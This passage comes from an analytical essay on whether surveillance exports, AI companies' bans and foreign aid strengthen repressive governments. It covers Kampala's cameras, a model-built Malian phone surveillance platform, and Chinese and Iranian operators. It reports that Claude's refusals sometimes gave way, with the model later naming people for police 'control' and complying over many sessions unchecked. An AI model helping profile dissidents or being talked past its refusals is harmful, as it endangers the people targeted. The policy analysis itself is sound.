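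If the account is right, foreign help added to repression in 2018 by giving the Ugandan unit the skill to get at the messages, rather than equipment. The government already had a motive, a target and the spyware. According to a 2020 Carnegie Endowment commentary, Uganda and Serbia both had strong incentives of their own to use digital tools against their opponents. A ban on exporting cameras would not have stopped two technicians from helping the unit in person.

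Many of Museveni's other methods needed no technical help. On 18 November 2020, security forces arrested Wine, by then a presidential candidate, before a campaign rally in eastern Uganda (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The police could find him without hacking because candidates advertise their rallies.

### Kampala's cameras

The protests that followed the arrest of Wine and another candidate were an early test of the camera network Huawei had built in Kampala, Uganda's capital. In 2015 Museveni accepted a Chinese-supplied system with 20 cameras at ten points in the city. By August 2019 the government had installed about 2,500 of a planned 3,200 cameras in and around Kampala, with other major towns to follow, according to Biometric Update. The whole programme cost $126 million. The police promised that it would sharply reduce violent crime, the South China Morning Post reported, while an opposition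 leader, Ingrid Turinawe, called it "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us".

The police confirmed in 2020 that they were using the cameras against suspects from the protests. The often-repeated figure of 836 is the total number of people they had arrested. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the cameras helped them track down some of those people, but the report doesn't give a number. No judge oversaw the system, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University.

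None of this measures the effect on crime. The number of arrests depends on how many people the police choose to pursue, so it can rise even as the streets become more dangerous. The technology may also reduce crime less than the police promised. A spokesperson for Uganda's criminal investigators said they had to rely on interviewing witnesses because they were short of officers and forensic experts, and opposition leaders thought the force was too corrupt and overburdened to identify criminals from footage. Such a shortage limits the technology's use against crime more than its use for repression, because a few officers can study footage of one large protest but not of burglaries and robberies in hundreds of places every night.

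The cameras went up over several years, so the police could have evaluated them without much difficulty by comparing reported robberies in districts that got them early with those in similar districts still waiting. Without such a comparison, Ugandans know what the cameras cost and that they were used against protesters, but not whether they delivered the promised benefit.

### Geedge and the replacement market

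Besides street cameras, governments buy systems that filter and monitor a whole country's internet traffic. In September 2025, more than 100,000 internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells such systems. Its backers include Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall. Journalists and human rights researchers who studied the files found customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

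The leak is valuable because it shows deals that neither the buyers nor the seller had announced, which a count of press releases would miss. But the files are better evidence of what Geedge sold than of what its customers would have done without it. Myanmar's generals were already cutting off the internet after their 2021 coup. Pakistan had an earlier filtering system with equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and Geedge supplied its replacement. In Pakistan, the import may have made existing filtering more thorough or just kept it going.

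Ethiopia had European suppliers too. *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (Woodhams, 2019) reports that the Ethiopian government obtained the spyware FinSpy from the British-based Gamma Group and infected people's computers using a picture of an opposition group as bait. It later allegedly bought eavesdropping software from the Italian company Hacking Team. A study that looks only at Chinese sales could therefore attribute repression to a Chinese firm when European products made it possible, or treat a country as having no imports when it had many.

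### Any threshold makes mistakes

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an April 2026 article by Jason Anastasopoulos of the University of Georgia and Jie Lian of Harvard, disputes the idea that AI can find a government's opponents before they act. Any system that predicts who is a threat scores people, and someone has to decide what score counts as dangerous. A low threshold flags more people who have done nothing, and a high one misses more real opponents. Better software reduces both errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian say it can't remove this trade-off, because organisers are rare.

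An invented country of 25 million people, 5,000 of them real protest organisers, shows the size of the problem. Suppose the software correctly flags 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It finds 4,500 organisers. It also flags about 250,000 people who have organised nothing, so only one in every 57 people on the list is what the police are looking for. Moving the threshold gives results like these, again with invented error rates:

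| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others wrongly flagged | Real organisers on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags 98% of organisers and 5% of others | 4,900 | 100 | About 1,250,000 | 1 in 256 |
| Middle: flags 90% of organisers and 1% of others | 4,500 | 500 | About 250,000 | 1 in 57 |
| High: flags 50% of organisers and 0.01% of others | 2,500 | 2,500 | About 2,500 | 1 in 2 |

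If checking each name on the middle list takes ten hours, the whole list would take 1,400 officers about a year. If officers skip the checks and punish everyone on it, they give a quarter of a million people, many of them loyal, a reason to hate the government.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the errors change over time as people learn which words and routes attract attention and avoid them. Local officials also hide trouble to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant, so the software is trained on falsified records. Much of its power may therefore come from people censoring themselves because they overestimate what the system can detect. This deterrence can fail, as it did in Iran, where women kept breaking the dress code after the government installed cameras to catch them. When millions joined protests in January 2026, the government relied on live ammunition, and the death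 toll may have exceeded 30,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude, because police can investigate the people on the list before acting against them. A person on even the middle list is about 88 times more likely to be an organiser than someone picked at random. A second check with the same accuracy, such as a language model reading each flagged person's messages, would leave about 4,050 organisers and 2,500 others if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the errors would overlap, since someone with suspicious friends may also write suspicious messages, so the result would be worse. Even so, cheap automated reading eases the bottleneck on which the argument depends. And some rulers may not mind punishing people wrongly, if fear spreads faster than anger.

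The argument also doesn't apply when the police already know whom they want. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this, and say that AI is good at confirming an existing suspect's identity. In Uganda, the police already knew who Bobi Wine was. In Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank customers' covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. This required a list of depositors and control of a public health system, but no prediction.

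The apparent contradiction with *AI-tocracy* therefore comes partly from a difference in subject. Facial recognition helps police find people who have already protested, and fewer people may then protest again. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, Peace Research Institute Oslo, 2026) notes that recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite the surveillance. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since unrest can rise nationally and still be lower than it would have been without the surveillance, but it is evidence against the idea that the technology makes a government unshakeable.

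Carrozza and colleagues think exported systems may matter most in countries that are only becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building neighbourhood committees and local police posts before it added AI, but a government without them can now buy surveillance technology instead. This is plausible, but they offer no figures for importing countries. Carter and Carter found the clearest effects in established autocracies, which suggests the opposite, although their results for poorly protected democracies don't rule it out.

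### What would settle it

Better data on timing would help most in telling the two explanations apart. Public records usually give only the year of a contract, but researchers need to know the day officials signed it and the day they switched the system on. If arrests of critics start rising at the signing, before the system is running, the government had probably already decided to crack down. The equipment is probably responsible if arrests rise only after the switch-on and only in the districts the system covers.

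Researchers could also compare governments that received the technology with governments that signed a contract but never got it because a loan fell through, the supplier went bankrupt or a new sanction blocked delivery. The two groups wanted the technology equally, so this comparison would remove much of the selection problem. Researchers would need lists of cancelled deals, which sellers rarely publish.

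Expert ratings can't show which step of the chain a product fixed. To find out, researchers need police and court files showing how officers first identified each person they arrested, and system logs recording each alert and whether it was a mistake. They could also use these records to replace the invented error rates above with real ones, and compare crime reports from areas with and without cameras to test the promises made in places like Kampala.

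Most of these records belong to the agencies that researchers want to study. Exporters and lenders could require buyers to disclose some of them as a condition of the sale, starting with the date the system was switched on and the name of the agency in charge. Other records may become public when a government loses power. Zambian voters removed President Edward Lungu in 2021, and if the police files on the four bloggers survive, they would show whether officers could have found the bloggers without Huawei's help.

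## Does refusing access to AI models stop a government?

Refusing access ought to work better for AI models than for street cameras, and its effects should be easier to study, because an AI company can monitor some of a customer's use and close the account the same day. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually detailed reports on state agencies and contractors using the companies' models against critics, and on how the companies responded.

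### What Anthropic caught

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. Its surveillance chapter covers operations that the company found and banned between January and July. People linked to the governments of Mali, Iran and China ran most of them, and a commercial surveillance firm ran another. All broke Anthropic's rule against surveilling and profiling people without their consent.

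This account comes from Anthropic itself and covers only what the company caught. No outsider has checked the logs behind it. Anthropic picked cases that were notable or new, and it doesn't say how many accounts it investigated or might have missed. It is sometimes unsure who the users were, and in one Chinese case it has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for state security. Anthropic also gains from looking vigilant, and its chief executive campaigns to keep AI from the Chinese government. But it also reports that its model sometimes helped for many sessions before anyone stepped in, which is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

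The selection also leaves out some successful refusals, because an officer who was refused on the first day and gave up would not make a notable case. The chapter is therefore good evidence that governments use commercial models for repression, but weak evidence about how often refusals work.

### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

Army officers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists. According to Anthropic, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE).

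The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks, roughly one per inhabitant. Its lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The layers above recognise people by voice when they switch SIM cards, flag anyone who uses encryption, infer when people are meeting secretly, and match phone users to the national biometric register. Officers can also keep watch lists tied to particular areas. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes an intelligence dossier on its owner.

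Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The part of the platform that writes dossiers originally required a warrant, but the operator asked to have that requirement removed. The check is now off by default, the system can keep the data indefinitely, and officers can request a dossier without showing any legal authority. So even a narrow ban on "unlawful" surveillance would have covered this project.

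Claude designed software and wrote code for this project, but the language model that writes the dossiers runs on the service's own computers. When Anthropic closed the account, the engineering help ended but the platform kept running, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The case also shows a gap in the export rules described earlier, which mostly restrict companies that sell surveillance products, because nobody exported such a product here. A poor country's intelligence service would once have needed a foreign vendor or a team of specialists for this work. Instead, one person did it for the service with a subscription that any software developer might buy.

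Anthropic does not report how many dossiers officers have requested, whether any led to an arrest, or what the consultant did after the ban. A system like this needs maintenance because phone companies replace equipment and change the format of their records, so it might slowly degrade without the consultant. But the consultant might have switched to another model the following week.

### Iran and China

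The Iranian and Chinese cases involved more people and more varied work. The table gives what Anthropic reported about the main ones.

| Operators | What they got from Claude | What Claude refused | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Iranian units tied to paramilitary and domestic security bodies | A new front end for a state case-file system, tools for unmasking anonymous users, analysis of opposition posts | Explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda | 16 accounts, 155,216 tweets analysed, 39 opposition and diaspora accounts named |
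| An Iranian developer of spying software aimed at people inside Iran | Code for the software and the pages that delivered it | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | 16 one-person organisations on free accounts |
| A probable Chinese contractor targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Profiles of vulnerable people, translation, recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic | Covert interrogation, fake personas in bulk | Chatter from over 100 WhatsApp groups |
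| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence office | Dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Presbyterian figures | No refusal reported | Thousands of investigations a month |
| Chinese municipal police and state security | Guidance on controlling petitioners, daily briefings on dissidents abroad | A weekly report on suppressing unrest, at first | 10 private citizens named for "control" |

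Claude mostly refused requests that revealed their purpose and mostly helped with those that looked like ordinary office work. The Iranian units could not get it to write propaganda, but it wrote much of their surveillance software. A Chinese security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the same details someone who wanted to join would ask for.

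A refusal did not always last, either. In the police case, Claude turned down the weekly report but later produced guidance that named ten people and listed measures against them, including stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for coercive "talks" and watching their movements. In another linked Chinese case, it complied over many sessions without anyone intervening. Anthropic says it is using both failures to improve its safeguards and training.

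The most striking finding is how much labour AI saved. A single office now does the religious affairs work that once needed many teams of analysts. An operator who spoke no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit people in Syrian dialect. He looked for people who were short of money or separated from their families, and noted who had relatives in Xinjiang, where Chinese police could pressure them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, as Axios reported in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. This fits Amodei's worry about repression that needs fewer helpers, but a person was still in charge in every case, and Anthropic did not show that any of the work led to a physical attack.

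One operation ended before it was in full use. In June Anthropic banned an account that it connects with S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user was sorting people from Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political loyalty, and had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the fake accounts against real targets. A ban at the pilot stage can keep the product from reaching the customer, whereas the ban in Mali came after delivery.

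### The police officer's status reports

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but that didn't stop the campaign. Taiwan News reports that OpenAI later found accounts posting similar hashtags and memes about her, and that none of the posts were made with ChatGPT.

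The same user regularly had ChatGPT review and edit reports on what the police called "cyber special operations", CyberScoop reported. OpenAI learned a great deal from the drafts, which described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, according to a story carried by the Californian broadcaster KEYT. Some operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in the US that their public statements broke the law. Others had forged documents from a US county court to get a dissident's social media account removed. OpenAI banned the user's account and published its findings in February. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, who called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

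When a police officer uses a chatbot for office work, the company that runs it can see what his office is doing. An immediate ban would cut off that information, so the company has a reason to monitor the account for a while before closing it. But the chatbot would keep editing police reports in the meantime. A sensible rule might be to immediately block anything that could hurt a particular person, and to delay the ban only until investigators finish identifying the victims.

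OpenAI found a second group a few months later. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked for public information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident abroad known as "Teacher Li", and for short insults to post at his team's account. The models refused to write personal attacks on him. Li's account also appears in Anthropic's report, because Chinese operators were monitoring it with Claude. So police and propagandists pursued the same man using both companies' models, and neither company could see the whole effort from its own logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes more generally that operators use different models at different stages of their work.

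Companies can partly solve this by sharing leads. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to its service, and Anthropic then found and removed an account that was producing pro-government Kenyan tweets in batches of fifty. Anthropic found no evidence that the Kenyan government was involved, but the case shows how one company's ban can lead to a ban at another.

### Microsoft and the moved archive

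Microsoft's break with an Israeli intelligence unit involved cloud storage as well as AI. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft ordered a review of its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

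By then the unit had already moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that it transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to put the data in Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft needed seven weeks to check the claims before it acted, and a customer can copy a large archive in much less time. Freezing the data on the day of the first article would have prevented the move, but Microsoft would have been seizing a government's files because of a newspaper report it had not verified. A contract can settle this in advance by allowing a short freeze during an investigation. Because Microsoft had promised not to look at its customer's data, it learned what the customer was doing from journalists.

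A company that judged customers by regime type would probably have accepted Israel, which holds competitive elections. Microsoft instead judged how one unit used its services, and it kept supplying cybersecurity to the rest of the state. Supporters of conditional engagement recommend this approach. It ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but the surveillance continued.

### How much time a refusal buys

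Unit 8200 could look for another cloud company. A police force that loses its AI model can look for another AI company or download an open-weight model, and the download is harder to prevent. Klein told Axios that Anthropic has seen operators move to open-source models once its safeguards or bans made Claude too troublesome. A refusal therefore delays a government by roughly the time it takes for a replacement to become good enough for the job and be installed.

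Whether refusing access stops a government depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models matched closed ones on standard tests 5 to 22 months later. In October 2025, using a broader index of ability, it put the average delay at about three months. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in late 2026. The lag is an average over many tests, so a model can be close behind in mathematics and much further behind in a language that few people write online.

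The delay also depends on how good a model the job requires. Suppose open-weight models lag the best closed models by twelve months, and the police need only what the best closed model could do six months ago. An open model will reach that level in six months, so the refusal delays them by six months rather than twelve. If they need only what closed models could do two years ago, a suitable open model already exists, and the refusal delays them by no more than the time it takes to install it. The table gives the delay in months for three sizes of lag.

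| What the job requires | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best closed model of today | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| The best closed model of six months ago | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| The best closed model of two years ago | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Much repressive office work probably belongs in the bottom row. Sorting posts by political loyalty, translating from a major language and summarising the foreign press don't need the newest model. None of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's report used its stronger Fable or Mythos models, and the Malian platform already used local models to write its dossiers. Building the platform was harder than running it, and belongs higher up the table. A refusal should therefore have the most effect before or during the engineering, and the least when the agency only needs a model to read messages.

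Hardware limits an agency that runs its own model, but not by much. Suppose each of 25 million phones sends 20 messages a day, a message averages 40 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and one chip reads 5,000 tokens a second. These figures are invented. Reading every message would then occupy about 46 chips around the clock. Writing 500 dossiers a day on known critics, each from 50,000 tokens of material, would occupy one chip for less than an hour and a half. Both tasks need far fewer than the roughly 760 advanced chips that count as "significant" under the new American rule on remote access. To read everything, an agency would still need a few dozen good chips and people to run them, which some ministries could not find quickly.

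The short lag weakens the argument for denying access to prevent permanent rule. In the earlier made-up example, withholding the tools for five years shortened a repressive government's expected rule by about 18 years, but withholding them for three months shortens it by only about one year. A five-year delay isn't possible for language models. It may be possible for large quantities of advanced chips, which can't be downloaded as models can.

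Refusing access also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI know about these operations because the operators were using their services. Once the operators move to a model on their own machines, the companies can't see their requests, refuse them or warn anyone. That is a bad reason to keep serving a customer, but it suggests that companies should collect what they can about the victims before they close the account.

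Similar displacement happens among spyware sellers. The Atlantic Council mapped the market from 1992 to 2024 and found vendors setting up subsidiaries in other countries to get around export controls. AI companies that enforce the same rules can make this kind of move less useful, as the tip about Kenya did, but they cannot recall published model files.

A company isn't obliged to sell just because the government could get a model elsewhere. That argument would excuse nearly any sale, and a company is responsible for its own part in an abuse even if a competitor would have taken its place. But the availability of substitutes does reduce the expected benefit of refusing. The invented country's police would probably have a working system within months of a refusal, so a donor or campaigner who wants to protect its journalists has to do more than persuade one company to refuse.

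### Governments that sign agreements

The Malian consultant and the Chinese police opened accounts without telling the company whom they worked for, but other governments are official partners. In May 2025, OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with building data centres at home, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country, and a fund for local start-ups. In return, the partners invest in OpenAI's wider Stargate data centre project. OpenAI described the programme as a way to spread democratic AI, and its list of democratic principles included "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control".

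The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The agreement, announced the same month, covered a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi and access to ChatGPT across the country. In July 2025 OpenAI also signed a voluntary, legally non-binding memorandum with the British government, in which both sides agreed to explore uses of AI in areas including justice, defence and education.

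Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda in February 2026. The health ministry gets help towards its goals of eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria and deaths in childbirth. Public-sector developers get Claude and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, with training and usage credits. In education, the agreement includes 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers and AI training for civil servants.

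Ron Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. His testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (Deibert, 2026), lists the Emirates and Rwanda among governments that hacked the phones of dissidents and refugees abroad over the past fifteen years or so. These cases don't prove that either government will misuse a language model, but they mean that a partner should ask which offices will hold the accounts.

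The Rwandan agreement is fairly close to what supporters of conditional engagement would want, because it mostly serves teachers and health workers. The Mali case suggests watching the part for "public sector developers", since a small intelligence service is likely to be short of engineers and the term could include people who build systems for the police. The published terms of these agreements cover the benefits in much more detail than the conditions for ending the agreements. An outsider can learn how many teachers will get licences, but not which ministries' developers will get Claude Code, who is allowed to see the logs, or what use would make Anthropic withdraw.

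A company also learns little from an official agreement about what the same state does elsewhere. While OpenAI was working openly with the Emirates, someone acting for Emirati officials was apparently using a model from its competitor Anthropic in secret. Anthropic removed the account, which ran an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, and has high confidence that the operation was linked to those officials. The user managed about 300 fake social media accounts and set up a front group that copied a real Swiss organisation's identity. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached anyone.

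In some ways, companies have more power over official partners than over covert users, because they know who the customer is and can write limits, audits and stopping rules into the contract. But that power is harder to use. Anthropic could ban the Iranian accounts without affecting anyone else, whereas ending a national agreement over one ministry's conduct might take licences away from teachers. Separate contracts for each ministry would reduce this problem. Ending an agreement also means a public quarrel with a government that may retaliate, as Anthropic has found with the US Defense Department.

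### What companies owe the people targeted

Neither a ban nor a contract helps someone who is already in a police file. After reading Anthropic's report, three Citizen Lab researchers took up this problem in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). They urge AI companies to do more about transnational repression and to treat it as its own category of threat, separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations. They base their proposals on the UN Guiding Principles. In its summary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), the privacy group anoni.net found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November.

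Their first request is for disclosure in a standard form. Anthropic's report is detailed, but Pundyk and colleagues think other companies may meet similar operations, and that nobody can compare them without a common format. Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, found it hard even to tell when AI was involved in a case of repression, because technology companies disclose so little. The burden of disclosure falls mainly on honest companies. A company that looks hard for abuse will report more of it than one that doesn't look, and may seem the more dangerous supplier. A required format would reduce this problem if it also made companies say how many staff were looking and for what. Operators can also learn from detailed reports what gave them away, so it is better for companies to share the most sensitive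 details with each other in private.

Their second request is that companies warn the people targeted. Google and Apple already notify users when they suspect that a state is attacking their accounts or phones. But the person in the dossier is often not the AI company's customer, so the company may have a name and a list of friends but no safe way to make contact. Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning whole communities in languages and formats they can use. Anthropic could, for example, tell Uyghur organisations that someone is recruiting informants in Syria, and how, without naming the people profiled.

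The Guiding Principles do not spell out a duty to warn individuals, and data breach laws fit poorly because they cover companies that lose people's data, not customers who type it in. The case for a duty is strongest when the danger is specific and the company can reach the person safely, as with the organisers of a public march in Canada. It is weaker for the ten people named by the Chinese police, who live under the government that is pursuing them. The police might read a warning email from abroad before they do and use it as evidence of foreign contacts. In Mali, the company would have to warn everyone with a phone, which it has in effect done by publishing.

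Warnings can also do harm when nobody follows them up. Deibert and his colleagues spent years interviewing people whom foreign governments had targeted online. Many withdrew from other exiles, and some gave up devices and apps because they couldn't tell which were safe. Their complaints to police usually led to nothing, though Deibert names the York Regional Police, in Ontario, as an exception that has built real programmes for victims. Some felt that their new country's security service saw them mainly as possible sources. A vague message about "state-linked activity" could add to this fear, so a useful warning has to include what the company saw, how sure it is and whom to contact. Where the police have no programmes for victims, companies could pay independent groups to run a helpline.

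The researchers credit Anthropic with stopping several operations before they were widely used, but point out that some refusals did not hold. To detect misuse, they advise companies to look for several activities together, such as monitoring social media, locating people, listing their weaknesses and guessing their politics, rather than rely on obvious words.

Human rights investigators and journalists use AI models for some of the same tasks as repressive governments. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of them used for repression, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 900 accounts used for repression and about 10,000 innocent ones. Automatic bans would punish many more innocent users than guilty ones, and some of the innocent users would be exiles documenting abuses. People therefore have to review the flagged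 accounts, which costs money and means that company staff read private conversations. A government customer that insists on keeping no records would escape this review.

The last proposal, from Pundyk and colleagues, is for companies to keep detailed records for later investigations and lawsuits, including whatever helps to identify the operator, according to the Chinese edition of the anoni.net summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026). Such evidence can matter years later. The Citizen Lab found in 2018 that someone had hacked the phones of Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in London. In January 2026 the High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay him more than £3 million for the hacking and for a physical attack on him, according to Deibert.

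Most victims get nothing like this. Police often cannot identify the attacker, and even when they can, the foreign state may be immune from lawsuits. Anstis and Michaelsen, in *How to Combat Transnational Repression*, want governments to clarify how far a state's human rights obligations apply beyond its borders. Better records would help police identify attackers but would not remove a state's immunity. A log of everything the probable Chinese contractor asked about Uyghurs in Syria would also be a file on those Uyghurs, which hackers could steal or a court could order the company to hand over. Laws differ on what a company may keep and for how long, and the researchers accept that this is unsettled. One workable arrangement would be to encrypt the records of a confirmed case, store them apart from other data, and let an independent body hold the key.

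### Following operators after a ban

The companies' reports mostly end at the ban, so they offer little evidence on whether operators found substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI know which fake accounts, websites and reporting templates belonged to each operation. Independent researchers could use these to check whether posts in the same style stopped after each closure, and for how long. They could also compare operations caught at the pilot stage with those caught after delivery, to test whether timing matters as much as the Mali case suggests. Companies would have to include unremarkable cases too, such as accounts that never came back after a refusal, because a sample of notable failures can't show how often refusal succeeds.

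The value of engineering help is easier to measure, because researchers can do it without building a real surveillance system. They could ask small teams of programmers to build something harmless of similar difficulty, such as a billing and fraud system that combines records from three phone companies. Some teams would use the best closed model, some the best open-weight model on their own machines, and some neither. Researchers should repeat the trial about every six months, because the results will change as open models improve. If the open-weight teams finish within a few weeks of the others, refusing a consultant like the one in Bamako would barely delay his client. If they need an extra year, or fail, spotting such projects early is among the most useful things an AI company can do.

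## Can aid build state capacity without strengthening repression?

An intelligence service that is short of engineers may get them from a foreign donor's training programme instead of hiring a consultant. Donors pay for data centres, identity registers and civil service courses in many countries where the police arrest the government's critics. They usually have good reasons, since the same governments run clinics and distribute food.

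In September 2009, a European aid official in Addis Ababa told Human Rights Watch that colleagues often said they should stop supporting the Ethiopian government, but "no one is going to leave. What is the alternative?" Half of Ethiopia's 85 million people lived below the poverty line, and 10% to 20% depended on food aid each year. If donors left, the poor would suffer for their government's conduct, but staying meant continuing to send money through the officials responsible for it.

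### How help reaches the police

Aid can strengthen repression through direct transfer, when a donor gives equipment or training to the police, the army or an intelligence service. It can also do so through diversion, when a donor helps a harmless office and officials then use that help to control people. For example, police may search a register that a donor funded to help clinics identify their patients.

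Aid can also free up the government's own money. Suppose a government plans to spend $10 million on clinics and a donor adds another $10 million. The government then cuts its own clinic spending by $6 million and gives a fifth of the savings to the security services. Clinics end up with $4 million more than planned, and the security services get an extra $1.2 million. Auditors would find nothing wrong, because every donated dollar went to a clinic. A donor can require the government to keep its own clinic spending at last year's level, but the government could still quietly cancel a planned increase.

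Withdrawing the aid does not simply reverse its effect, because a ruler who depends on the police will probably protect their budget and let the clinics close. The donor could end $4 million worth of health care without taking back the $1.2 million.

### Ethiopia: seeds, training and telephones

Aid to Ethiopia rose from $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion between 2005 and 2008 while its politics became more repressive, according to OpenDemocracy's *Ethiopia* (2010). This could be a coincidence. For *Development without Freedom* (2010), Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 200 people in the capital and in 27 districts across three regions to find out what happened to the money.

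The largest programme put $3 billion over three years into district budgets for farming, roads, health and schools. In 15 districts, people said local officials had denied seeds and fertiliser to farmers who supported the opposition. In 16 districts, people said opposition supporters were also shut out of a $2 billion programme that paid hungry families for public works. Some officials offered to "forgive" opposition members who wrote a letter expressing regret for their politics.

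Regional officials said a World Bank-led programme to train civil servants was the main source of funds for mass sessions on the ruling party's ideology. A dozen civil servants said their managers had used a linked efficiency scheme to dismiss them for their opinions. Dismissed workers have a reason to blame politics, but donors and officials who ran the scheme agreed that it was open to manipulation.

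Prime Minister Meles Zenawi denied any policy of discrimination. In the Embassy of Ethiopia's *Response to Human Rights Watch Report of 19th October 2010*, his government said donors had already examined such allegations and found them baseless. But the study the donors had commissioned in response to the allegations stated that it was not an investigation and did not try to prove or disprove them.

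The donors' main defence was that there were "clear safeguards". They had checked and found that districts that voted for the opposition did not receive less money. But the ruling party controlled every district, and officials could discriminate between households within a district. Suppose a district can help 300 families, and 30 of the poorest 300 support the opposition. Officials strike off those 30 and add 30 loyal families who are slightly better off. The district's budget is unchanged and 90% of the money still goes to families among the poorest 300, but all 30 opposition families have lost their food. A senior World Bank official responsible for the programme admitted that its monitoring would not catch this.

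Human Rights Watch did not choose its interviewees at random, so its evidence shows that officials in many places punished opponents in this way, but not how many families went without aid. Donors said they would act if the problem were widespread, but admitted they had no way to measure it. They monitored their programmes jointly with the government. When farmers from the Tigray region tried to talk to a researcher, officials detained the farmers and deported the researcher.

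Human Rights Watch's *They Know Everything We Do* (2014) described phone and internet surveillance in Ethiopia, based on interviews with more than 100 people in 11 countries. Police showed a former opposition member a list of his calls and played him a recording of a conversation with his brother. The state owned the only phone company, and officers obtained such records without the warrants the law required. Chinese, European and other foreign companies had supplied the technology.

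Ethiopia's government had bought some of the world's most advanced surveillance equipment but used it much less than Ethiopians feared, because it lacked skilled staff and its departments didn't trust one another. The researchers warned that surveillance might spread if the staff became more skilled. Donor-funded engineering training could therefore have helped the security services more than additional equipment. The researchers urged the World Bank and other donors to carry out human rights due diligence on telecoms projects, with help from independent monitors.

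### The EU Trust Fund for Africa

The European Union created its Emergency Trust Fund for Africa in 2015 to address the causes of irregular migration, and the fund has paid for projects in 26 countries. Almost three-quarters of its money came from the European Development Fund, a budget for aid to poorer countries. Six campaign groups, including Privacy International, complained that the fund was helping African governments watch their own people. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact* lists their examples. Under one project, the authorities in Niger received surveillance drones, cameras and software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a phone mast to identify nearby phones. Some projects included training in surveillance techniques. Libya received patrol boats and satellite communication equipment,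 despite allegations about how its coastguard treated migrants. Other projects helped build biometric databases, which identify people by their faces or fingerprints.

The European Commission, which managed the fund, replied that no law obliged it to assess the effects on human rights beforehand. It said that its experts reviewed each proposal, that it could suspend funding, and that the main responsibility lay with the recipient governments. It had also told one of the groups that it had no mandate to check how a country used the tools after a project ended.

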